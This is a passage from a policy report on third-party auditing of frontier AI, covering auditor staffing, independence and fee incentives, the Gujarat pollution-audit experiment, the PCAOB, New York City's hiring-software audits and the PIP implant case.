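The researchers then asked what kinds of people different AI audits need. The table applies their answers to the biological-weapons claim, with illustrative examples in the last column.

| Type of audit | People needed, according to Stein and colleagues | Work on the biological-weapons claim |
|---|---|---|
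| Governance | Compliance auditors | Check whether managers saw the test results before they approved the release |
| Security | Security professionals | Find out whether a thief could copy the model's weights |
| Benchmarks | Machine learning engineers | Run a standard set of questions about pathogens |
| Adversarial tests | Biologists and machine learning experts | Try to get around the safeguards and draw out hidden knowledge |
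| Wider effects | Social scientists | Compare how people perform with and without the model |

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, including those to national security. Private firms under public oversight could do most governance and security audits, as well as simple black-box benchmarks. These audits and tests are better established, and most do not expose information that would help an attacker. A public body could also appoint outside experts to its teams, such as a university biologist, without employing them permanently.

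The comparison is better evidence of how governments divide the work than of how they should divide it. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the nine regimes catch faults, and they acknowledge that politics and history shaped the regimes. Aviation regulators may do more of the work because the public fears plane crashes, not because public auditors are better at preventing them. There is still a good argument for the recommendation, because adversarial tests can produce instructions that a government would not want many private firms to hold.

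Stein and colleagues estimate that a public auditor might need hundreds of full-time employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. They scaled auditing staff numbers from the other industries to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. They call the result a rough first approximation, partly because revenue does not determine how many audits an industry needs (a company can double its sales without releasing another model).

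A different calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. The researchers assume that up to a dozen auditors may have to collect evidence on a single threat. If a public body examined four threats in each of 20 major models a year, with 12 people on each threat, it would need 80 full-time staff for month-long examinations and 240 for three-month examinations. Neither figure includes the people who would develop new tests or oversee private auditors.

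An authority that audits AI systems directly would need many specialists on its staff. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which directly assesses complex products such as medical devices, technical specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams. An authority that only oversees private auditors can employ more generalists, but if none of its staff can test a model, it will struggle to recognise a private auditor who can't test one either.

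The staff would also need access to the developer's model, facilities and security systems, and some would need security clearances. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to have access to private auditors' information, so that these bodies can learn from audits they did not conduct. In several of the nine regimes, such continued access helped public bodies write more standardised guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. If AI follows the same course, governments may need the largest number of technical staff in the early years, when experienced people are hardest to find.

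Few private organisations have all three skills at that scale. A large accounting firm has many people who can examine controls, but it would usually have to bring in specialists to test whether a model gives help with pathogens. An evaluator such as METR is strong at testing models but weaker at examining controls, and as a small non-profit it could not examine every major model. Stein and colleagues advise auditors to specialise in one or two areas. This makes sense while methods are developing, but somebody else then has to combine the results.

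A lead auditor could hire specialists for each part, as at AAL-3, but it would still need someone on its own staff who could judge their work. The EU's AI Act requires this of notified bodies that subcontract. If the lead auditor cannot tell whether the biologists' questions were too easy, its signature adds no assurance to their report.

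## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor must also be willing to report any serious fault it finds. An auditor is independent if it has no ties that would give it a reason to soften or exaggerate its findings. It can be independent in some respects but not others. METR takes no payment for assessing developers' models, but it needs their permission to examine a model before release. An accounting firm might have a legal right to see every document but still lose a large client if it writes a harsh report.

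### Six questions to ask about an audit

Who selects the auditor matters even when everyone is honest. Suppose ten firms offer to audit the biological-weapons claim. All ten would report exactly what they believe, but only two would consider the model's safeguards adequate. If the developer asks all ten for their views before it signs a contract, it can hire one of those two, and the public will never learn what the other eight would have said.

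Who pays the auditor also matters. Payment has the most influence when the fee depends on the result, but even a flat fee can sway an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year, especially if it has few other clients.

Whoever sets the scope decides which faults the auditor can find. An auditor may be free to reach any conclusion and still have agreed not to examine the model with the worst safeguards. Control over access, including its timing, has a similar effect. A developer that knows when the tests will run could tighten the model's filters for that week.

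Other people benefit from an auditor's candour only if the auditor has the right to publish its findings. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies and too little access for a proper evaluation, so nobody should describe it as having audited either model.

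Finally, an auditor may be reviewing its own work. METR advises developers on their frontier safety policies. If it helped a developer decide how much help with pathogens from a model is too much, and later audited that policy, it would be judging its own advice. The conflict would be smaller if METR only checked whether staff follow the policy, because it isn't responsible for their conduct. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that the California governor's experts could consider having independent third parties write safety plans. If that became law, it could create the same conflict, because an organisation that had written a developer's plan would be a poor choice to verify it.

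### What candour costs an auditor

Suppose a developer pays its auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the client for four more years. The auditor discovers that the model helps beginners grow a pathogen, and thinks that reporting this would carry a 30% chance of losing the client. The auditor's expected loss from reporting it is 30% of $8 million, or $2.4 million.

A regulator could impose a $10 million penalty for knowingly issuing a false clean report. This would deter the auditor only if the chance of being penalized exceeded 24%, making the expected penalty more than $2.4 million. That chance may be hard to reach. If a quarter of hidden faults eventually become public, and the regulator can prove in half of those cases that the auditor knew, the chance is 12.5%, and the penalty would have to exceed $19.2 million to deter the auditor.

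This calculation counts the whole fee as a loss, although an auditor that loses a client also saves the cost of the work. If a quarter of the fee is profit, candour costs the auditor $600,000 and the required chance of detection falls to 6%. But if the auditor also sells the same developer $6 million a year of consultancy at the same profit margin, the required chance rises back to 24%. This is why independence rules often restrict an auditor's other business with the client.

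A large penalty has less effect on an auditor that cannot pay it. A small firm with $3 million in assets can lose at most $3 million, so if honest reporting would cost it $2.4 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80% for the penalty to deter dishonesty.

There is some evidence that fees affect judgement in this way. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

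Auditors may not be aware that a client is influencing them. Max Bazerman and his co-authors argue that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. If they are right, penalties for deliberate falsehood will not deter much of the bias, and changing who hires and pays the auditor may be more useful.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

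Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. The state regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in a study of the scheme, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

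In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. About half of the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

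The researchers also arranged these repeat visits, or back-checks, at some factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

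Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system, mainly because they had reduced water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of it, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but it issued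 closure warnings or had the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300. Their estimate leaves out some of the cost of reducing pollution.

The researchers tested all the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. In 2015, Gujarat made random assignment and double-checking part of its rules, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits each factory, and factories pay a fixed price.

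#### What carries over to AI

The experiment gives good reason to doubt that certification and written independence rules are enough, because Gujarat had both, along with mandatory rotation, and its audits were still unreliable. It also suggests that reformers should focus more on who chooses and pays auditors than on the auditors' character. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but they believe all markets for third-party audits share the underlying conflict of interest.

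Back-checks could work for some AI tests. An overseer could keep a copy of the model the auditor examined and repeat a random fifth of the pathogen questions. In the fee example, a 20% chance of detection would not quite deter an auditor from falsifying one result. But if the auditor falsified five results, the overseer would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of repeating at least one of them. Covering up a serious fault will often require several false results, so even modest back-checking could deter it.

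Other findings are much harder to check this way. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but repeating a three-month study of how well volunteers perform laboratory tasks with the model's help would be expensive. No instrument can measure whether a board took a warning seriously. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An overseer of AI audits could have a developer weaken one filter in the copy of the model it gives the auditor. This would resemble the planted-fault tests researchers have used to measure competence, except that the auditor would not know a test was under way.

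Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were available, and an audit took about one day in each of three seasons. Very few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and a new auditor may need months to understand the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they have to learn a lot about each client. They expect reputation to matter more in a market with only a few auditors, but say recent American experience suggests that reputation is not enough without oversight.

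Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because accurate audit reports exposed them to punishment. If nobody can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, a more truthful audit may change very little.

### The yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act offers an example of independence rules for auditors of large technology companies. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must be independent of the company and have no conflicts of interest with it. It must not have provided other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to provide any for 12 months afterwards. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not carry out these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row.

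The law also requires the platform to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and to publish the report, although it may remove confidential information. An auditor under Article 37 is therefore in a stronger position than an invited evaluator of AI models, who depends on a contract for both access and publication. But the platform selects and pays the auditor. The 12-month rule does not stop an accounting firm from selling the same platform unrelated services, such as tax advice, and the prospect of losing that income could influence its report.

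While the Commission was preparing detailed rules for these audits in 2023, it heard that too few organisations were both competent and independent. According to NTIA, the Mozilla Foundation warned that many likely auditors had ties to the industry. Platforms published their first reports in late 2024, and most had hired one of the four largest accounting firms. These firms have the staff for such large audits, but they also do a lot of other business with technology companies.

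In some of the reports, auditors found that platforms had failed to meet particular obligations, but this does not establish how accurate the reports were. Auditors in Gujarat also reported some violations, and only the back-checks revealed how many they had left out. Article 37 does not require anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditors' work, so readers can't tell from the published opinions whether the independence rules have made auditors more truthful.

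### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator that refuses payment may still have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, METR staff member Rif Saurous said evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. This pressure exists even if nobody makes a threat, because an evaluator knows that the developer can choose someone else next time.

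METR lists 19 of its 22 assessments as partnerships with companies. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so METR can assess them whether or not the developers like its conclusions. If METR lost the goodwill of a company with closed models, it could still test the public versions, but it could not examine unreleased models or the company's internal records.

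Developers also give evaluators free use of their models, usually as an allowance of tokens. METR says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its "evaluations, research, and engineering". An evaluator needs tokens to test the developer's own model, but tokens for its other research are closer to a gift. They may be worth a lot, as the free model use in METR's Hugging Face investigation was, and the evaluator would have to pay for them if the relationship ended.

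An evaluator could reduce this dependence by paying for the tokens it uses in other work and disclosing the value of the rest. Public computing resources might also help. According to CalMatters, Newsom's panel recommended funding CalCompute, a planned public cloud service, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. CalCompute could run open models for evaluators but could not give them access to closed ones. The surcharge would also make audits more expensive, and evaluators that charge no fee would contribute nothing.

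#### People who may want to change sides

Employees can have conflicts of interest even if their organisation has none. A biologist at an evaluation non-profit may hope to work for a developer that pays several times as much. She may hesitate to embarrass her future colleagues, or she may want to impress them by finding a difficult flaw. A former employee of the developer has useful knowledge of its systems but may still own shares in it.

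Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships and imposing cooling-off periods on people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with the client only during the audit, so they could apparently apply the week after they sign the report. A longer ban would prevent this, but so few people can test frontier models that a one-year ban on working for the other side could leave an audit team without its best candidate. It might also discourage researchers from becoming evaluators. A rule that bars a person from auditing a former employer, but lets her audit its competitors, would do less damage.

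### The dispute over effective altruism

Some of President Trump's officials distrusted AI evaluators for a different reason. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose followers use probability estimates to decide how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slowing AI development because they fear AI could cause human extinction. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

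Critics reasonably argue that an evaluator who thinks AI could kill everyone may interpret ambiguous evidence as alarming, or choose tests likely to produce frightening results. Evaluators can also have a financial motive to find evidence of danger, because donors who worry about extinction may give more to those that do. Evaluators, donors and developers' safety staff may know one another socially, which could make an evaluator lenient with one company and harsh with its rival. If most evaluators have the same fears, they may all neglect the same ordinary harms.

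But people who worry about a danger are often the first to learn how to test for it. Eastland describes the groups officials distrusted as the best suited to the work, so excluding them would leave fewer competent evaluators. Worrying about crashes does not make an aircraft inspector less reliable. Evaluators with strong beliefs can also report evidence that does little to support those beliefs. For example, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

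Sacks's word "pseudoscience" is a criticism of evaluators' methods, which are a separate issue from their beliefs. Poor tests will give poor results even if the tester has no connection to effective altruism, and a sceptic should be able to repeat good ones. Evaluators who fear AI may have a motive to find problems, and officials who want rapid AI development have a motive to discredit evaluators who find them.

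The direction of an auditor's bias affects how readers should interpret the report. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault. An anxious auditor gives adverse reports to 90% of the faulty systems and 40% of the sound ones. Only 36% of her adverse reports are correct (180 of 500), but only 4% of the systems she clears are faulty (20 of 500). An auditor who wants to please developers gives adverse reports to 40% of the faulty systems and 2% of the sound ones. His adverse reports are correct 83% of the time (80 of 96), but 13% of the systems he clears are faulty (120 of 904).

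Readers can learn something from an auditor with a bias if they know what the bias is. A clean report from an auditor who fears AI is quite reassuring, while an alarming report from the same auditor should be checked with a second test. Readers can't make this adjustment when an auditor favours particular companies and they don't know which ones. It is therefore more important to disclose concrete ties, such as a donor who owns shares in a developer, than an auditor's general views about AI. Excluding people for their views would also give officials an easy way to remove auditors whose findings they disliked.

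The White House has since become more open to outside evaluation. Some of the evaluation organisations have met the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Trump endorsed external auditors in the Accord. But the companies choose those auditors themselves, so they could still use the dispute as a reason to avoid the most demanding ones.

### Remedies and what they cost

The table compares five ways of making auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

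| Remedy | What it takes away from the developer's managers | What they may still control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Direct payment of the auditor | The choice of auditor | A levy and an organisation to manage it |
| Mandatory rotation | The ability to reward one auditor indefinitely | The choice of successor | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems |
| State assignment | The choice of auditor | Much of the evidence | Officials must match auditors to jobs, and may favour some for political reasons |
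| Public auditors | Both the choice and the payment | Much of the evidence | Specialist salaries, and exposure to the government's own interests |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Sole control over what the board hears | The auditors' working environment | Permanent staff, with little direct reassurance for outsiders |

A *pooled fund* would collect money from all developers and pay auditors at fixed rates. At the $2 million fee in the example, auditing the six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost $12 million a year plus administration, which would not be a heavy burden on companies of that size. But Duflo and colleagues point out that with central payment alone, companies would still have a reason to shop for a favourable auditor. An auditor known for strictness would receive the same rate per audit but get fewer audits.

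*Rotation* limits how much an auditor can gain from pleasing one client. In the fee example, an auditor in its last permitted year has no future fees from that client to lose by being candid, though it may still want to look lenient to other developers. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. Rotation also fits badly with Brundage and colleagues' proposal that a lead auditor at AAL-3 stay for several years. A single fixed term of perhaps five years, which the developer could neither shorten nor renew, would give the auditor time to learn the systems while removing the hope of reappointment.

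*State assignment* takes the choice of auditor away from developers, so a firm's reputation among them for leniency or strictness does not affect how much work it gets. According to CalMatters, Newsom's panel recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, and that it license auditors and revoke the licence of any that lose their independence or technical expertise.

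Choosing an auditor purely at random would be risky when only two or three firms can do the work, because a cybersecurity specialist might be assigned to test for biological risks. The state could first identify the firms competent for a particular task, then choose among them at random. It would also have to guarantee the auditor access, since a developer that cannot choose its auditor could still limit the access of one it did not want.

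If officials assigned auditors, they would gain some of the influence that developers lose. A government might avoid strict auditors when a large employer threatens to leave the state, or prefer them when it wants to look tough before an election. The dispute over effective altruism suggests some officials would also be tempted to choose auditors by their beliefs. Random selection from a published list would limit officials' influence, provided they could not easily change the list.

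Public auditors don't depend on developers for fees or future contracts, and they may be easier to trust with dangerous information. But a government that buys AI for its armed forces or wants to win a technological race also has a stake in the result. It might keep an unfavourable finding secret for reasons of national security, and the public would have no way to tell whether the secrecy was necessary. Public auditing is also one of the slower remedies, since Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body might need hundreds of staff.

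#### Internal auditors who report to the board

An *internal audit function* is a team within a company that examines its controls and reports directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such teams are standard in listed companies and financial firms. A chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it. This gives the auditors some protection from the managers whose work they examine.

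The internal audit function could review models, the security and monitoring systems around them, and how the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues consider model audits the most direct check on dangerous abilities, but also the most expensive kind and the quickest to go out of date. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer. For the biological-weapons claim, an internal auditor could check at every release whether staff had repeated the pathogen tests and whether managers had seen the results, while an outside auditor might come only once a year.

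A company can employ these auditors itself, hire an outside firm or combine the two. With an in-house team, fewer outsiders see sensitive information, but the team's salaries and careers depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a mix, with an internal chief who brings in outside specialists. The chief can decide who sees which information, and the outsiders add credibility. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to give someone responsibility for providing the board with this kind of assurance, but lets them choose how to organise it.

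Internal auditors who report to the board are more independent of management, but not of the company. If the founder controls the board, their independence from management may also be weak. Outsiders usually don't see their reports either, so internal audit cannot replace an external auditor. It can make the external auditor harder to mislead, because the external auditor can ask for the internal team's earlier findings and check whether management acted on them.

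## Who checks the auditors, and what follows when they fail

A hospital that can't judge an AI auditor may rely on an accreditor that can. But the hospital probably can't judge the accreditor either, so it needs another body to check the accreditor, another to check that one, and so on. If the chain stops at a body nobody checks, the hospital has no obvious reason to trust that body more than it trusted the auditor.

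The last checker in the chain can be fallible, as long as people outside the chain can discover its mistakes and hold it accountable for them. Most working systems combine several ways of making this possible.

A public authority can be the final check on auditors because judges can overturn its decisions and voters can replace the politicians who appoint its leaders. However, judges and voters do not know how to test a language model, and they usually act after a scandal. They are more likely to notice an authority taking bribes than approving weak tests.

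Under peer review, auditors examine one another. Peers have the necessary expertise, but they may be lenient because they know they will be reviewed too. American accounting firms used to review each other. Around the end of 2001, Deloitte & Touche gave its rival Arthur Andersen a clean review, weeks after Andersen's client Enron had gone bankrupt in an accounting scandal.

Auditors can also publish their methods, so sceptical readers can repeat the work instead of trusting anyone. This works for tests of open models, but not for the biological-weapons claim, because those test questions have to stay secret. A second team could repeat the tests in private, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, but readers would then have to trust the second team.

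Finally, the law can make auditors pay for the harm their carelessness causes. The fear of a lawsuit gives them a reason to check their own work, so nobody has to watch them all the time. This works only if someone notices the harm, connects it to the audit and can prove that the auditor was careless.

### The board that inspects American auditors

The energy company Enron hid large debts from its investors, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which took over supervising public companies' auditors from the profession itself.

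A firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. They pick some of the firm's audits, favouring risky ones, then read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to justify its opinion, but do not redo the audit. The board publishes what it finds about individual audits, but its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls stay secret if the firm corrects the problems within a year.

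The board can fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing or revoke the firm's registration. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, oversees the board. It appoints the board's members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court. The president appoints the SEC's commissioners with the Senate's consent, which gives voters indirect influence over the board. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on money from the firms it inspects.

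In 2023, inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits they examined. Inspectors favour risky audits, so the figure doesn't apply to audits in general. Many of the accounts may also have been correct despite the lack of evidence. But investors who read only the published opinions could not have told which audits were deficient.

There is some evidence that inspections improve auditors' work. Several foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, which allowed the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux to compare auditors who could expect an inspection with auditors who could not. In 2016, he reported that those who could expect one were more likely to disclose weaknesses in a client's controls and to warn that a client might fail. Other differences between the two groups may have contributed to this result.

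The regress has also been a practical problem for the board. Between 2015 and 2017, former board staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff used the lists to improve the files for those audits. The scheme came to light because someone inside KPMG reported it. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and cheating in its internal training exams.

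When an auditor loses its right to work, its clients need a replacement. In May 2024, the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a registered firm that it accused of copying old working papers instead of doing proper audits. The affected work appeared in more than 1,500 filings, and the firm's clients had to find new auditors quickly. If a state suspended one of California's IVOs, its clients might have nobody else to test their models.

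#### An equivalent for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a private non-profit so that it could pay more and change its methods faster than a government could, but a government would have to approve its standards. The body would accredit auditors, check their work, publish analyses of the audit market, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation for serious violations.

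They also suggest giving a second auditor the same access as the first and having it repeat the audit. This would go further than the PCAOB's inspections, because an audit can be perfectly documented even if its test was too easy. But it would be expensive, and developers would have to share their secrets with another group of outsiders.

To keep the industry or a single government from controlling the body, Brundage and colleagues propose varied funding sources, many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and a role for several governments in appointing and removing them. International involvement matters because other countries can block a national inspector. China blocked the PCAOB from inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for years, and allowed full inspections in 2022 only after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

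The comparison with accounting is weakest on two points. The PCAOB can rely on detailed accounting rules, whereas specialists still disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. The PCAOB also oversees well over a thousand firms, while an AI board might oversee a dozen, hire most of its inspectors from them and lose many of those inspectors back to them. That would make something like the KPMG leak more likely. Even before specialists agree on how to evaluate models, the board could usefully check whether auditors tested the released model, recorded what the developer withheld and drew conclusions that follow from their results.

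Desai of Schellman and the auditor writing for Federal News Network both have a stake in the rules they propose for their own trade. Minimum qualifications would be a small burden on an established, accredited firm and could keep out smaller rivals. Independent review of finished audits would expose such a firm to criticism, so its support for that proposal deserves more weight. Desai also warns that assurance must remain affordable for small developers, even though that would mean lower fees for firms like hers.

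### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried making AI audits compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, an independent auditor must examine the tool for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

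The auditor mainly calculates *impact ratios*. If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

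#### Why a missing audit proved nothing

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students spent up to half an hour per employer searching, as a determined job applicant might, for audit reports and notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

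The study could not establish that any particular employer was breaking the law, although about 95% appeared to be. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different legal duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to publish its reasons. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

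An employer without a published audit might not use software the law covers, might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

Several auditors interviewed for a companion study described employers who paid for an audit and then did not publish the results. The employers' lawyers may have had a sensible reason, since a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination claim much larger than the fine. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 over a year for a single continuing violation.

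The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. The researchers could not establish whether employers were hiding bad results, but they learned of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

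#### Audits that measured the wrong thing

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the analysis. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. That looks worse than the figure from Cornell's smaller sample, but the two figures measure different things, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

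Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows "test data" if an employer has too few real records, and about 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In some cases, the auditor used a computer program to generate random scores for invented applicants. Because the tool did not produce those scores, such an audit cannot show whether the tool discriminates.

Even real records often had gaps. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all *x* unknown applicants belonged to it:

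selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 27% (40/150, if none of the 50 advanced) to 60% (90/150, if all of them did). With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.53 to 1.2. When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the method's assumption about unknown applicants is extreme. If those applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

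One auditor gave a "passed" label even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm failed anyone.

Combining data can also hide bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's own worked example appears to merge applications for different jobs, and even from different employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women for an engineering job, but 30% of men and 50% of women for a nursing job. In each job, the group with the lower rate has an impact ratio of 0.6. In the merged data, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, so the ratio is 1.

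Most of these practices were lawful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that the city's rules leave auditors much of the choice over what evidence to use and how to interpret it. An honest auditor can follow the rules carefully and still tell an applicant very little about the employer.

#### The Comptroller checks the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". His staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

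The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. Department staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped with the technical questions.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and publication. The department had relied on lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union to find the 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that carries out these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

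*Null Compliance* says the law depends on complaints and gives the department no power to investigate without one. The Comptroller found that the department may act without a complaint but rarely does. Both could be partly right, since anyone can read an audit on a public website, but the department would need stronger powers to make an employer that has disclosed nothing reveal its software.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, use the technology office's expertise and review audits more thoroughly. But it declined to search routinely for violations nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the 17 violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. The Comptroller, an elected official, could embarrass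 the department but apparently could not compel it to do either.

### The breast implants that kept their certificate

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Before a manufacturer could sell implants in the EU, a notified body had to approve their design and the manufacturer's quality system. PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The approved design used medical silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

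TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors did not examine the company's business records or order tests of finished implants. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. British experts later estimated that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

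PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in the German courts that TÜV Rheinland would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. If a company sells many more implants than it could fill with the approved silicone it buys, it must be using something else.

The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. The Court of Justice answered in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. The Court of Justice also held that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a patient can claim damages from one.

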